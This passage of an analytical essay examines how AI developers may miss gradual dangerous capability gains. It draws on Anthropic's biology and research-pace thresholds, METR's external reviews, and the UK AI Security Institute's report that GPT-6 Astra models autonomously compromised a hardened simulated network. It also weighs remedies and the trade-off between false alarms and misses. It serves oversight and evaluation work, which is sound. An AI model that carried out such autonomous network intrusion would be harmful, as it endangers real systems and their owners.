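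Anthropic has also changed its threshold for automated research. For Opus 4.6, the threshold was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, and for Mythos Preview, it was whether the model could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic revised it again before the August report. Each change may have been an improvement, and METR's objection about partial automation supports the first. But the changes make it harder to see how far the models have moved towards the threshold.

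Biology is a clearer example of small steps. Anthropic had teams of experts use its models on difficult research scenarios. Graders estimated that, without the model, the work would have taken 8.4 working days for the teams that used Opus 5.5 and 15 for those that used Mythos 5.2. Of the 32 participants who used Mythos 5.2, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without it.

Mowshowitz called the results a modest improvement and wrote that "the frog continues to boil". The estimate rose about 1.8-fold, from 8.4 to 15 days. Three more 1.8-fold increases would take it to about 85 days, though each would look like the last. Anthropic has not said what figure would have triggered the threshold, and Mowshowitz wants it to clarify this.

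The graders' figures may exaggerate the gain, as in METR's survey of technical workers, because people may do work with a model that they would otherwise have skipped. The estimate could also change with different teams or graders. However, the teams had problems with the software around Mythos 5.2, which may have lowered their results.

There is a good case that Anthropic was right not to trigger the biology threshold. Graders rated how feasible each team's plan was, and no plan scored above 3 out of 10. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision and thought there was only a small chance that this improvement had crossed the threshold. He objected that someone may eventually work around these weaknesses, and that Anthropic's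 method might not give any warning beforehand.

### A gain that everyday use would not reveal

Some gains are obvious, but only in the right test. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the hardest of the institute's simulated company networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to compromise it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did so in every run they completed, without human help.

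The network was hardened, and the institute had not planted a way to break in. Both models did original security research. But the task was easier than a real attack because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. If Sol did not have the same extra access, the error could have caused part of the difference.

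A change from never succeeding to always succeeding takes few trials to detect. If the older model failed all ten of its runs and the newer model succeeded in all ten, the older model's true success rate would probably be below 26% and the newer model's above 74%.

But people who use ChatGPT for letters or recipes could compare Sol with Astra for years and learn nothing about this ability. Even on the individual hacking tasks Irregular used, the differences between the two models were mostly modest.

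In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat one of the institute's easier networks, which was small and weakly defended. In less than eight months, models from two companies went from beating that network to beating a large, hardened one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168, so expense would do little to limit such an attack.

### What each remedy would have caught

Developers could guard against missed gains in several ways. The table compares how these would have helped with three of the cases above.

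| Remedy | Weak evidence on Opus 4.6 | Research pace near two in July | Success on the hardest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retesting fixed reference models | No | Partly | Yes |
| Adding up gains since the last formal decision | No | Yes | Yes |
| Finer survey answers | Yes | Partly | No |
| Outside review | Yes, but late | Yes, but late | Yes |
| A safety margin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A threshold on measured pace | No | Yes, if set below two | No |

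In the biology exercise, retesting an old model alongside each new one would show whether the increase from 8.4 to 15 days came from the model or from different graders. But it would take twice as much of the experts' time, and it can't help when the new model passes every task.

Adding up gains across releases would have been more useful for research pace. A developer would compare each model with the last one it assessed in full, and reassess once the total gain reached a set amount. If each release is 15% better than the one before on some measure, the fifth is about twice as good as the starting model. A 50% threshold would trigger reassessment at the third release, when the total gain is 52%.

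Better surveys would take little effort. METR recommended offering an answer such as "under 1%", or letting employees write any percentage, along with neutral wording and more respondents. Percentages would have shown how worried the five employees were, and whether the other eleven were confident or nearly undecided. But they would not make employees better judges, so METR also recommended publishing measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently Anthropic's methods use computing power and how much it spends on research.

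Outside review found the most, but the reviews came late. METR caught the inaccurate summary of the Opus 4.6 survey and reported that the July models might have crossed the threshold. Its review of the first report came out in May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Its review of the July models came out almost four months after the period ended, by which time Anthropic had released newer ones.

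Reviewers also depend on the company they review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's first review, but it did not, and it made no redactions. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). During the longer investigation that autumn, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. In August, Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an external review of the Risk Report but had not.

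A safety margin means acting before the evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI did this when it wrote that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for Astra. The UK institute says its result supports that rating for both Astra models. If Anthropic had used the same standard for research pace, its private estimate of just below two would have justified acting in August.

Measured pace is a good basis for a threshold because it captures many small improvements that no single test would show. But measuring it takes time, and a sudden acceleration could be months old before the estimate clearly showed it. Even with a year of models from after October 2025, METR's interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A new skill such as breaking into a hardened network would also barely change an index of average ability, so a developer needs separate tests for the most dangerous abilities.

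None of these remedies helps if the safeguards fail. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had a gap from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had correctly decided that its models needed the filters but had not noticed that some chats were running without them.

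### Missed gains and false alarms

With a safety margin, a developer catches more dangerous gains but also raises more false alarms. The uncertainty in METR's estimate gives an idea of this trade-off for a developer that measures its research pace with the same precision and acts when the estimate reaches a certain value.

| Act when the estimate reaches | Chance of missing a true pace of 2 | Chance of a false alarm at a true pace of 1.3 |
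|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | under 1% |
| 1.75 | about 20% | about 3% |
| 1.5 | about 4% | about 19% |

A developer that waits for an estimate of 2 before acting will miss a true doubling in the pace of progress half the time. Acting at 1.5 would nearly eliminate these misses, but would also trigger an alarm about one time in five when progress had accelerated by only 30%.

Which of these is best depends on what each mistake costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed gain. A developer should act when the chance p that the model has crossed the threshold satisfies

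p > F / (F + M).

If missing a dangerous model is as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the chance of a dangerous gain is above 50%. The Opus 4.6 survey used the same cut-off, so it would have been precise enough only if a miss were no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the developer should act above 1%, which is the level METR suggested for the lowest answer. With a chance of a little over one in three that research pace had doubled, acting makes sense once a miss is about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

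False alarms can do harm. Stronger safeguards may block legitimate work in biology or cybersecurity, and a developer that delays a release may lose customers to a less careful rival. People may also stop taking warnings seriously after several turn out to be wrong.

The burden of an alarm depends on what it requires the developer to do. According to METR's summary of the February report, if Anthropic became less confident that Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold, it would have to make its Risk Reports more comprehensive. Fuller reports take some staff time and perhaps cause some embarrassment, so they are worth writing even when the chance of having crossed the threshold is small. Halting a release is far more disruptive and calls for stronger evidence. A developer could therefore publish fuller reports and invite outside review at an estimated pace of 1.5, and keep the most disruptive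 measures for stronger evidence of a doubling.
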